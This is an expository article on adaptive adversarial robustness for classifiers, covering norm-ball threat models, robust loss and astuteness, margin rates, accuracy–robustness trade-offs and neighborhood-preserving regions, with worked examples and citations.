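# Adaptive adversarial robustness: letting the data distribution decide which input changes a classifier must ignore

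## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust to small input changes?

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. It is adversarially robust if an opponent cannot make it output a wrong label by any slight change to the input. Researchers usually count a change as slight if it stays within a set distance of the original input, and they use the same distance for every input. In adaptive adversarial robustness, the amount of change that the classifier must ignore varies from input to input and depends on the distribution of the data.

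Two papers from 2021 are the starting point. In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) argue that using one radius for all inputs is artificial, because classes lie farther apart in some parts of the data than in others, and a classifier should withstand larger changes where they lie farther apart. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) argue that the process generating the data determines whether a small perturbation justifies a change of label, so robustness has to be a local requirement. Chowdhury and Urner note in their survey of related work that the two pairs worked independently. They published their argument as *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

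In adaptive robustness, the requirement on the classifier adapts to the data, whereas in computer security "adaptive" describes an attack that adapts to the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues call such attacks the de facto standard for evaluating defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and they circumvented thirteen published defences by tailoring attacks to each.

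### From imperceptible changes to balls

Modern interest in the problem began with image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for very small changes to images that would make accurate neural networks mislabel them. They found such a change for every image they tried, usually too faint for a person to notice, and called the altered images adversarial examples.

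The best-known example came a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph of a panda that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly and shifted each pixel value up or down by 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered copy a gibbon. Reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduce the picture.

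Goodfellow and colleagues computed how the network's training loss (its numerical measure of error) changes with each pixel, then shifted every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Such faint shifts can matter because their effects add up across pixels. For example, if a linear model computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, then shifting every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction moves the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This total can be large even when $\epsilon$ is tiny, because an image may have a hundred thousand pixel values.

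Behind all this is an intuition that Szegedy and colleagues stated outright: a small perturbation cannot change what kind of object an image shows. If a person cannot tell the altered panda from the original, it is still a panda, and any change of label is an error. The trouble is that a computer has no ready test for what a person can tell apart. Researchers therefore substituted a norm, a formula that measures the size of a change. Write the change as a list of numbers $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d)$, one per pixel value. The two most common norms are

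$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| .$$

The $\ell_2$ norm measures straight-line distance, while the $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single value. Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Brightening all four by 0.1 is a change of size 0.2 in $\ell_2$ and 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$. Brightening only one pixel by 0.2 is also a change of size 0.2 in $\ell_2$, but its size in $\ell_\infty$ is 0.2, twice that of the first change. The ball of radius $r$ around an input $x$, written $B_r(x)$, contains every input within distance $r$ of $x$ under the chosen norm.

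Goodfellow and colleagues justified the $\ell_\infty$ ball by measurement precision rather than eyesight. They argued that a classifier should not respond to differences finer than the precision of the camera or file format, provided the problem has well-separated classes. Later work mostly left this condition implicit. They also allowed changes much larger than camera precision. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they let every pixel change by a quarter of the range from black to white, reasoning that each pixel records little more than ink or no ink and that people can still read the result.

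By 2018, Goodfellow had given up imperceptibility as the aim. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes the ball around a known image as a way to get labels without asking people to label arbitrary inputs, which is slow and expensive. Researchers instead give every input in the ball the known image's label, so the radius should be as large as possible without the true class changing. Goodfellow used this criterion to compare norms on MNIST, leaving out the digit 1. In $\ell_2$ distance, the closest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart, while a 4 was 4.8 away from a noisy copy of itself. An $\ell_2$ ball big enough to include the noisy 4 could therefore include a change of digit. In $\ell_\infty$ distance, the noisy copy was 0.3 away and the closest pair of different digits were 0.76 apart, so a ball could include the noisy copy without reaching any of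 the other digits compared.

The ball is not a good model of human vision under either reading. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment in which no norm in this family matched what people perceive. It also surveys 32 papers and finds that 27, each with over 100 citations, used such norms in their attacks. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) defends the ball on the narrower ground that it makes the adversary's power explicit and reproducible.

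### The distribution and its best classifier

The rest of the subject needs a few definitions from statistics. Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and that examples $(x, y)$, each an input with its label, arrive at random from a fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$. It has two parts. The first, $\mu$, gives the probability of meeting an input in any given region. The second is the probability of label 1 at each input,

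$$\eta(x) = \Pr(y = 1 \mid x).$$

The support of the distribution is the part of the input space where it produces data. Formally, $x$ belongs to the support if every ball around $x$ has positive probability under $\mu$. Labels are deterministic if $\eta(x)$ is always 0 or 1, so that the input determines the label, and noisy otherwise. For example, if 70% of the people who wrote a particular scrawled digit meant a 4 and the rest meant a 9, its label is noisy, with $\eta(x) = 0.7$ if label 1 stands for "4".

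The Bayes classifier is the classifier with the lowest possible error for the distribution. It picks the likelier label at each input:

$$g(x) = 1 \text{ if } \eta(x) \ge \tfrac12, \qquad g(x) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

It predicts "4" for the scrawled digit and is wrong three times in ten, but no other rule could do better from the input alone. When each input has only one possible label, its error is zero.

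Nobody who trains a classifier knows $\eta$. A learning method sees only a sample of $n$ examples and produces a classifier from it. The method is consistent if its loss approaches the best possible loss as the sample grows. Write $L(h)$ for the expected loss of a classifier $h$, $L^*$ for the lowest expected loss that any classifier attains, and $h_n$ for the classifier that the method produces from $n$ examples. Consistency requires that for every $\epsilon > 0$ and $\delta > 0$ (here just two small numbers), once $n$ is large enough,

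$$\Pr\left( L(h_n) \le L^* + \epsilon \right) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

The sample size needed may depend on the distribution, so consistency does not guarantee any particular rate of convergence. Consistency also depends on the loss, so a method can be consistent for ordinary error but not when $L$ measures robustness.

### Robust loss and astuteness

A perturbation type, also called a perturbation set or threat model, is a rule $U$ that assigns to every input $x$ a set $U(x)$ of changed versions that an adversary may use. The ball $B_r(x)$ is one choice of $U(x)$. Another, from *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021), is the set of all images that the human eye cannot distinguish from $x$. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and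 wants to evade a copyright filter. Viewers will put up with cropping and other obvious changes as long as they can enjoy the fight, so the relevant $U(x)$ contains videos that look quite different from the original.

Given a perturbation type, the robust loss of a classifier $h$ on an example $(x, y)$ is

$$\ell^U(h, x, y) = 1 \text{ if some } z \in U(x) \text{ has } h(z) \ne y, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

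The set $U(x)$ normally contains $x$ itself, so the robust loss is 1 whenever the classifier mislabels $x$. Fixed-radius robustness is the special case $U(x) = B_r(x)$ with the same $r$ for every $x$.

Astuteness is the same quantity counted from the other side. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, define it for balls as the share of examples on which a classifier is both accurate and robust. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri extend it to arbitrary regions:

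$$A_U(h, \mathcal{D}) = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left( h(z) = y \text{ for all } z \in U(x) \right),$$

which is one minus the expected robust loss. The average over the distribution is essential. Wang and colleagues point out that if one demanded a minimum radius at every conceivable input, only a constant classifier would qualify, since any classifier that uses both labels has a boundary somewhere and the inputs beside it can tolerate almost no change. Astuteness asks for robustness only around inputs that the distribution produces.

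With balls, an example has robust loss 1 for one of two reasons. Either $h(x) \ne y$, so the label is wrong to begin with, or $x$ lies within $r$ of the decision boundary, the border between the inputs that $h$ labels 0 and those it labels 1. Chowdhury and Urner call the inputs near the border the margin area of $h$:

$$\{x : h(z) \ne h(x) \text{ for some } z \in B_r(x)\}.$$

Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 test images correctly, and 30 of those 95 lie within $r$ of its decision boundary. Its ordinary error is 5%, its robust loss is 35%, and its astuteness is 65%.

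Only the first of the two causes depends on the true label. The margin area depends only on $h$ and $r$, and a classifier that outputs 0 for every input has no margin area. An input also counts as a failure when the true label changes within distance $r$ and the classifier correctly changes with it, so a badly chosen radius can conflict with accuracy.

### Who chooses the radius

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri observe that practitioners usually set the radius before training, because robust loss is undefined until someone specifies $U$ and the common training methods need $U$ from the first step. Adversarial training, the standard method, repeatedly searches the ball around each training image for a damaging change and trains the classifier on the altered images. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) notes that training procedures often have the perturbation set "hard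 coded", although people care about natural or imperceptible changes. A shared radius also lets different groups compare their results.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes current benchmark practice. RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests them with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack, run at one radius per norm. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the reference radius is 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, it is 4/255 and 3.0. These radii are conventions, and the balls they define differ a good deal. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and shifting each by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ change of about 1.7, more than three times the $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5.

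Model rankings depend heavily on the choice of reference radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied the radius, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under $\ell_2$, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under $\ell_\infty$. They propose to score each model on its whole curve of robust accuracy against radius. This removes the arbitrary reference radius, but each point on the curve is still measured with one radius for all images. The reference radii already differ between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the field in effect accepts that a suitable radius depends on the data, but it mostly sets the radius for a whole dataset rather than for each image.

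### Where the distribution is silent

The data distribution determines the Bayes classifier only on its support, which makes it difficult to use the Bayes classifier as the standard for robustness instead of choosing a radius. Under that standard, a change of label would be an error where the Bayes classifier keeps its label and legitimate where it switches. Outside the support, however, there are no data and $\eta$ has no meaning, so a Bayes classifier can label that region in any way and still have the lowest possible error.

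Perturbed inputs often land in regions where the data distribution has little or no probability. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image rarely finds. If natural images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel patterns, as is commonly assumed, then almost any small shift moves an image off that surface. The robust loss assigns the label of $x$ to every point in $U(x)$, including points off the surface. Choosing a radius therefore amounts to claiming that this label is correct even where the distribution doesn't define one.

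Classifiers with the same accuracy can differ in robustness, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let inputs with label 0 fill the interval from 0 to 1, and inputs with label 1 the interval from 3 to 4. A classifier that switches from 0 to 1 at the point 1.1 makes no errors, and neither does one that switches at 2. But at the input 1, the first classifier tolerates a shift of only 0.1 towards the other class, while the second tolerates a shift of 1. To choose between such classifiers, both founding papers add the rule that a point outside the support takes the label of the closest class region, which puts the switch at 2 in this example.

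## Why can one radius not suit every input?

An example on a line shows how one radius can be both too large and too small for the same data. Suppose the data are spread uniformly over three intervals. Inputs in $[0, 1]$ and $[6, 7]$ are positive, and inputs in $[1.2, 2]$ are negative. The intervals have a total length of 2.8, so negative inputs make up $0.8/2.8$ of the data, or about 29%. The input determines the label, so the Bayes classifier makes no errors. Extending it to points off the support with the closest-region rule gives the nearest-support Bayes classifier, which here changes its label at 1.1 and 4.

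The inputs 1 and 1.2 have opposite labels and lie 0.2 apart. Once $r$ exceeds 0.1, the balls of radius $r$ around them overlap. No classifier can then reach a robust loss of zero, because it would have to give points in the overlap both labels. The nearest-support Bayes classifier fails at every input within $r$ of its boundary at 1.1. For $r$ between 0.1 and 0.9, the share of such inputs is $(2r - 0.2)/2.8$, which is 7% at $r = 0.2$ and 36% at $r = 0.6$.

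At $r = 0.6$, a classifier can do better by labelling the whole line positive. It then fails only on the negative inputs, so its robust loss is 29%. Moving the boundary cannot lower this loss. Suppose a classifier is robustly correct at some negative inputs, and let $a$ be the leftmost of them. It must assign the negative label to everything within 0.6 of $a$, so it fails at every positive input in $[0, 1]$ within 1.2 of $a$, which covers a length of $2.2 - a$. It also fails at the negative inputs to the left of $a$, which cover a length of $a - 1.2$. These lengths add up to 1.0 wherever $a$ lies, compared with 0.8 for labelling the whole line positive.

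The all-positive classifier is wrong on 29% of data that another classifier labels perfectly. A classifier that turns negative at 1.6 instead of 1.1 has the same robust loss as the all-positive one and an ordinary error of only 14%, but it is also not robustly correct at any negative input. The optimum also changes abruptly at $r = 0.5$. Up to that radius, the perfectly accurate classifier has the lowest robust loss, but just above it, no optimal classifier is robustly correct at any negative input.

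The nearest negative input to the input 6 is 2, four units away. A ball of radius 2 around 6 would not reduce accuracy, although its radius is twenty times the largest that is safe at the input 1. If we use $r = 0.1$ for every input to protect accuracy, a classifier that turns positive only at 5.9 counts as perfectly robust, even though a shift of just over 0.1 from 6 can make it output negative. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri draw a similar situation in the plane, with inputs A and B so close together that large balls around them overlap, and an input C that could withstand a much larger change.

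### When the best classifiers disagree

Chowdhury and Urner show the conflict with two inputs. One always has label 0, the other always has label 1, each appears half the time, and the distance between them is less than $r$. The accurate classifier gives them different labels. Its error is 0, but its robust loss is 1 because the ball of radius $r$ around each input contains the other. A constant classifier has no decision boundary, so it fails only at the input it mislabels. Its robust loss is 1/2, the lowest any classifier can achieve.

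The most accurate classifier and the most robust one therefore disagree on half of the data, so no learning method can be consistent for both losses. A method that approaches the lowest robust loss ends up with an error of 1/2, and one that approaches zero error ends up with a robust loss of 1. More data does not help, because the conflict comes from the choice of $r$. Chowdhury and Urner note that Zhang and colleagues published a very similar construction in 2019.

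They also prove that the conflict disappears, meaning the lowest robust loss equals the lowest ordinary error, if and only if some Bayes classifier has a margin area of probability zero. The proof uses the fact that any classifier's robust loss is at least its ordinary loss.

If a Bayes classifier has no data in its margin area, its robust loss equals its ordinary loss, which is the lowest possible error, and no classifier can have a lower robust loss. If instead every Bayes classifier has some data in its margin area, each has a robust loss above that minimum. At every input in the margin area, its robust loss is 1, while its expected ordinary loss is at most 1/2 because it picks the likelier label. Any other classifier has an ordinary loss above the minimum, so its robust loss is above the minimum too.

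The robust loss can reach zero only if the input determines the label and inputs with opposite labels lie at least $2r$ apart. One close pair of class regions therefore limits the radius for the whole distribution, as the gap between 1 and 1.2 does on the line.

### Choosing the radius from the margin rate

Few distributions leave a clean gap between the classes, so Chowdhury and Urner replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of degree. The margin rate of a distribution is the probability that an input lies within distance $r$ of the boundary of the nearest-support Bayes classifier $h^B$:

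$$\Phi(r) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left( h^B(z) \ne h^B(x) \text{ for some } z \in B_r(x) \right).$$

A distribution is called strongly separable if $\Phi(r) = 0$ for some positive $r$. The distribution on the three intervals is strongly separable because $\Phi(r) = 0$ for $r$ up to 0.1. For $r$ between 0.1 and 0.9, $\Phi(r) = (2r - 0.2)/2.8$.

Their theorem turns the margin rate into a rule for choosing $r$. Fix a tolerance $\epsilon$ and pick any $r$ with $\Phi(r) \le \epsilon$. Write $h^{rB}$ for a classifier with the lowest robust loss at that radius, $L^r$ for expected robust loss and $L$ for ordinary error. Then

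$$L^r(h^B) \le L^r(h^{rB}) + \epsilon, \qquad L(h^{rB}) \le L(h^B) + \epsilon .$$

The accurate classifier is nearly as robust as possible, and the robust classifier is nearly as accurate as possible. With a tolerance of 5%, the three intervals allow a radius of up to 0.17.

The proof starts with $h^B$, whose robust and ordinary losses are the same outside its margin area, so $L^r(h^B)$ is at most $L(h^B) + \epsilon$. Every classifier's robust loss is at least $L(h^B)$, which gives the first inequality. Since $h^{rB}$ has the lowest robust loss, its robust loss is also at most $L(h^B) + \epsilon$, and its ordinary error is no larger than its robust loss. When the input determines the label, $L(h^B)$ is zero, so the share of the data on which $h^{rB}$ errs, which is also the share on which it disagrees with $h^B$, is at most $\epsilon$.

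With noisy labels, the two classifiers can have similar losses but be very different. Chowdhury and Urner spread data evenly over two rectangles, $[-2, -1] \times [-1, 1]$ and $[1, 2] \times [-1, 1]$. Label 1 has probability $\frac12 + \frac{\epsilon}{2}$ in the upper half of each rectangle and $\frac12 - \frac{\epsilon}{2}$ in the lower half. The Bayes classifier separates top from bottom, so its boundary runs through the data. A classifier that separates the left rectangle from the right one is correct only half the time, but its boundary lies in the empty gap between them, so its robust loss is also 1/2.

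Because the labels are almost pure noise, the Bayes classifier gains only $\epsilon/2$ in accuracy over the rival, and the inputs near its boundary soon cancel that gain. Its robust loss is $r + (1 - r)\frac{1 - \epsilon}{2}$, which exceeds 1/2 once $r$ is larger than $\epsilon/(1 + \epsilon)$. The margin rate here is simply $r$, so radii between $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ and $\epsilon$ satisfy the theorem's condition, yet the rival beats the Bayes classifier while disagreeing with it on half of the data. (The 2021 workshop paper gives a margin rate of $0.5r$ and a changeover at $\epsilon/2$, which do not fit the rectangles in its own proof.)

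A radius slightly larger than the theorem permits can also be harmful, even without noise. If the same two inputs are now a distance $D$ apart, with the boundary halfway between them, the margin rate is 0 up to $r = D/2$ and then jumps to 1. Chowdhury and Urner state that the optimal classifiers disagree on half of the data at any radius above $D/2$.

When $r$ is just above $D/2$, a classifier with the lowest robust loss, 1/2, may mislabel one of the two inputs, but it doesn't have to. The constant classifier attains this loss and mislabels one input. An accurate classifier also attains it if its boundary runs right beside one of the inputs, because it gives up robustness only at that input. Once $r$ exceeds $D$, each ball contains the opposite input, so every classifier with the lowest robust loss must mislabel one of them. But even when $r$ is between $D/2$ and $D$, minimizing the robust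 loss alone does not favor the accurate classifier over the constant one.

### A safe radius can still be too small

Even someone who knows the distribution and picks a radius that does not reduce accuracy can get a poor result. Chowdhury and Urner show this with four equally likely points in the plane. On the left, $(-1, 0.9)$ has label 0 and $(-1, 1.1)$ has label 1. On the right, $(1, 0.9)$ has label 0 and $(1, 2)$ has label 1. The left pair is 0.2 apart, so the largest safe radius is 0.1.

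A horizontal boundary at height 1 is perfectly accurate and robust at $r = 0.1$. But it passes only 0.1 above the point $(1, 0.9)$, although the nearest point with the other label is 1.1 away. A boundary that rises towards the right could stay 0.55 from both right-hand points and protect the left-hand pair just as well. Both boundaries have zero robust loss at $r = 0.1$, so minimising that loss does not favour the better one. Any radius large enough to give the boundaries different losses on the right-hand points would make the balls around the left-hand points overlap.

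Together, these constructions are the argument for Chowdhury and Urner's conclusion that robustness has to be local. They prove that a shared radius can fail badly, but they are all small and artificial, so they don't show whether it fails on the data people care about.

### Is the conflict inherent in real data?

Training for robustness tends to lower accuracy. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) puts the drop at 35% for certified training, which builds a proof of robustness into training. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, note that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images and widen the differences in performance between classes.

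*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) analyses this for linear classifiers on normally distributed classes. It separates an effect that lowers accuracy on every class from a further effect of class imbalance. On the three intervals at $r = 0.6$, the whole loss of accuracy falls on the smaller class.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2019 that such losses may be unavoidable. Their argument rests on a distribution that *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) restates in numbers. Labels $y$ are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One feature matches the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the many remaining features is a normal variable with variance 1 and mean $sy$, where $s$ is small. A single one of these features is weak evidence, but their average is nearly conclusive.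 The adversary may shift every feature by $2s$, which is enough to give the weak features of a positive example the distribution they have in negative examples. Any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least $1 - \gamma$ then has an astuteness of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\gamma .$$

For $p = 0.95$ and an ordinary accuracy of 99%, the ceiling is 19%.

The bound holds because some attacked examples look like unattacked ones. In 5% of unattacked examples, the first feature points to the wrong class and the weak features point to the right one. A classifier that is 99% accurate can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, so it must usually follow the weak features. After an attack, an example whose first feature is right looks just like one of these, but the weak features now point to the wrong class. The classifier usually follows them anyway, so it is right on at most a fifth of such examples.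 They make up 95% of the data, which gives the bound of 19%.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that this distribution is unlike real images. Its classes overlap, because the first feature is sometimes wrong and normal variables can take any value. The bound also applies only to an adversary who can shift features by at least the distance between the class means. Such an adversary turns a typical positive example into one that is more likely to be negative under the distribution, so the Bayes classifier is right to change its label. The example therefore seems to show that the radius is too large for this distribution, not that accuracy conflicts with every kind of robustness.

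*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* supports the same conclusion, because the ceiling depends on which features the adversary can change. If the adversary cannot change some features, and those features together predict the label with a higher probability $p'$, then $p'$ replaces $p$ in the bound. With $p' = 0.99$, the ceiling for a classifier with 99% accuracy rises from 19% to 99%.

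Yang and colleagues then measured how far apart the classes lie in four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes). For every training and test image, they searched for the closest training image with a different label. Distances are in $\ell_\infty$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Balls around two images cannot overlap if the radius is less than half the distance between them, so the last column gives the largest safe radius for the training set.

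| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

The usual radius is below the safe limit in every row, and the margin is smallest on SVHN. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet also has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. Even the change that Goodfellow and colleagues allowed on MNIST, a quarter of the brightness range, would be safe by this measure.

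Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier exists if different classes lie at least $2r$ apart. This classifier gives each point the label of the closest class region. An input starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. If it moves by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so its label stays correct. The founding papers use the same rule to label points outside the support.

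They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not the data. In their experiments, the three most robust methods had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two of them.

The measurements cover finite sets of images, so the class regions of the underlying distribution may come closer together than any two sampled images from different classes. Yang and colleagues accept this but argue that such close pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. Their argument is fair for average performance on benchmarks with clean labels and well-chosen classes, but weaker for data in which ambiguous cases are common.

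*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* computes a lower bound on the robust loss of any classifier on a given dataset, without assuming that the classes are separated. It uses a graph-like structure that records which examples conflict under the adversary's allowed changes. Yang and colleagues report that earlier calculations of this kind gave a bound of zero on standard datasets at the usual radii.

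Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approach the question through volume. Earlier theorems had suggested that every classifier must have adversarial examples. For data on a sphere in $n$ dimensions, one such theorem gives the probability of an adversarial example within distance $\epsilon$, for inputs of the smaller class, as at least

$$1 - \alpha\beta\, e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2},$$

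where $\alpha$ is the highest density of that class and $\beta$ is a constant that depends on $n$. When the data are spread out, this approaches 1 as $n$ grows. But a class packed tightly into a small region has a very high peak density, and the bound can then fall below zero and rule nothing out.

Pal and colleagues prove that some packing of this kind is necessary. If a classifier has a robust loss of at most $\delta$ against $\ell_2$ changes of size $\epsilon$, then a fraction $1 - \delta$ of at least one class's probability must lie in a set of volume at most $C e^{-n\epsilon}$, where $C$ is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. This is because robustly correct inputs lie at least $\epsilon$ inside the region with their label, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is close to its surface. For example, removing an outer layer only 0.01 thick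 from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, leaves about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of the volume.

Packing alone is not enough, because all the classes might occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition that limits overlap. Suppose each class has at least $1 - \delta$ of its probability in its own set and at most $\gamma$ within $2\epsilon$ of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust loss of at most $\delta + \gamma$. Their condition resembles the separation that Yang and colleagues measured, but it allows a small share of close cases, much as the margin rate allows a small share of inputs near the boundary.

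One of their examples shows that a classifier can be robust even when the classes touch. On a high-dimensional sphere, the first class lies within distance 0.1 of a fixed point, with every distance up to 0.1 equally likely, and the second class covers the rest evenly. A plane between them is robust against small changes, because a shift of 0.01 can move only a tenth of the first class across it and almost none of the second, which in high dimensions lies mostly far away.

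Pal and colleagues infer that natural images may be packed in this way from the fact that people recognise them robustly, but they did not measure it. Their theorem proves that the classifier exists but gives no general method for finding it. A classifier can also have a low robust loss without being good. They point out that if 95% of images show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is very robust. It misclassifies the smaller class, as the optimal rule does on the three intervals.

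All this weakens the claim that the usual radii force a loss of accuracy on standard image datasets. It does not affect the four-point example, where the shared radius does not reduce accuracy. The distances in the table are minimums, so a few close pairs determine the safe radius for every image in the dataset, including images that could have a much larger one. The debate continues, and *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives further examples of trade-offs for both kinds of algorithm.

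### Scoring a changed input by its own label

Another approach keeps the radius and changes what counts as a mistake. On the three intervals with $r = 0.6$, the usual robust loss counts an error at the input 1 if the classifier labels 1.2 correctly, because it requires a constant label within the radius. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* attributes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to this requirement, and proposes a robust error under which the ideal model's output can vary around an input.

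The most direct version compares each changed input with its own true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) and Gourdeau and colleagues (2019), whose work Chowdhury and Urner discuss, both study definitions of this kind. Let $c(z)$ be the true label at $z$. A classifier $h$ now fails at $x$ if

$$h(z) \ne c(z) \text{ for some } z \in B_r(x),$$

whereas under the usual loss it fails if $h(z) \ne c(x)$ for some such $z$. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) sets these two readings side by side. It rejects a looser one that only asks for a constant label, right or wrong, because a classifier that always gives the same answer would satisfy it.

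Under the true-label definition, a classifier that is correct everywhere has zero loss at any radius, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict at the optimum. But small errors can greatly increase the loss. Suppose that on the three intervals a classifier turns negative at 1.25 instead of 1.1, and that the true label between the intervals is the label of the closest interval. The classifier mislabels 1.8% of the data, but at $r = 0.6$ it fails at every input within 0.6 of the mislabelled stretch, which is 41% of the data.

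The growth can be much faster in high dimensions. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes how theorists take the set of points that a classifier gets wrong, enlarge it by the adversary's budget, and calculate how much probability the enlarged set must contain. On some distributions, a small budget is enough for the enlarged set to contain nearly all the probability, so any imperfect classifier must have adversarial examples. The survey calls this property concentration of measure. Despite its name, the property occurs in spread-out data, whereas Pal and colleagues require data packed into small volumes.

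To apply the true-label loss, an evaluator must also know the true label $c(z)$ at every point an adversary might reach, whereas the usual loss requires only the labels of the test inputs, which the dataset supplies. A theoretical model can specify the true labels of the whole space. With noisy labels, however, it is unclear what $c(z)$ should be even on the support, and *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* notes that such uncertainty makes this kind of robustness especially hard to attain.

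The distribution defines no $c(z)$ for points off its support. If points in the gap between 1 and 1.2 take the label of the closest class region, those labels come from the nearest-support rule, not the data. For photographs, people would have to supply the missing labels by judging the altered images one by one. The founding papers avoid scoring points beyond a class boundary by giving each input a region that stops before the label changes.

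## Which changes should be ignored if the distribution decides?

For a region to stop before the label changes, every point near an input needs a label, including points off the support, where the data leave the Bayes classifier undetermined. Both founding papers supply the missing labels with the nearest-support Bayes classifier. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call it the neighborhood preserving Bayes optimal classifier, and Chowdhury and Urner call it the margin-canonical Bayes classifier. To construct it, divide the support into two class regions by the likelier label: $S^+$ contains the inputs with $\eta(x) \ge \frac12$ and $S^-$ contains the rest. Then choose a metric $\rho$, a rule for measuring distance, and let $\rho(z, S)$ be the distance from a point $z$ to the closest part of $S$. Each point gets the label of the closer class region:

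$$h^B(z) = + \text{ if } \rho(z, S^+) \le \rho(z, S^-), \qquad h^B(z) = - \text{ otherwise.}$$

An input in the support is at distance zero from its own class region, so it keeps its Bayes label, and only inputs outside the support get new labels. This formula is from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, and it labels an input positive if it is equally far from both class regions. Chowdhury and Urner allow either label for such inputs.

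The rule differs from copying the label of the nearest training example. With noisy labels, an example drawn from $S^+$ may have a negative label, but $h^B$ still treats its location as positive. Yang and colleagues, who used the closest-region rule for well-separated classes, note that their classifier is the same as the nearest-neighbour classifier only when the class supports are known or the sample is infinite.

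This boundary appeared earlier in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018), which calls it the decision axis and defines it for classes without label noise. Around most points, a growing ball touches one class of data first. The decision axis consists of the points around which the ball first touches two classes at once. For two separate circles of the same size, it is the straight line with the largest margin.

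On the three intervals, the boundary points are 1.1 and 4, the midpoints of the gaps, although any other points in the gaps would give the same accuracy. Chowdhury and Urner remark that their results would also hold with another Bayes classifier as the reference, so the midpoint is a convention for treating the classes evenly and doesn't follow from the data. Both papers still use $h^B$ as the ideal when they judge other classifiers.

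### The neighborhood preserving region

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give each input a region of its own. For an input $x$ in $S^+$, the neighborhood preserving region is

$$V_x = \{z : \rho(x, z) < \rho(z, S^-)\},$$

the set of points that are closer to $x$ than to any negative input. For an input in $S^-$, the two classes swap places. The requirement is astuteness with $U(x) = V_x$, so a classifier succeeds on an example if it outputs the correct label throughout $V_x$.

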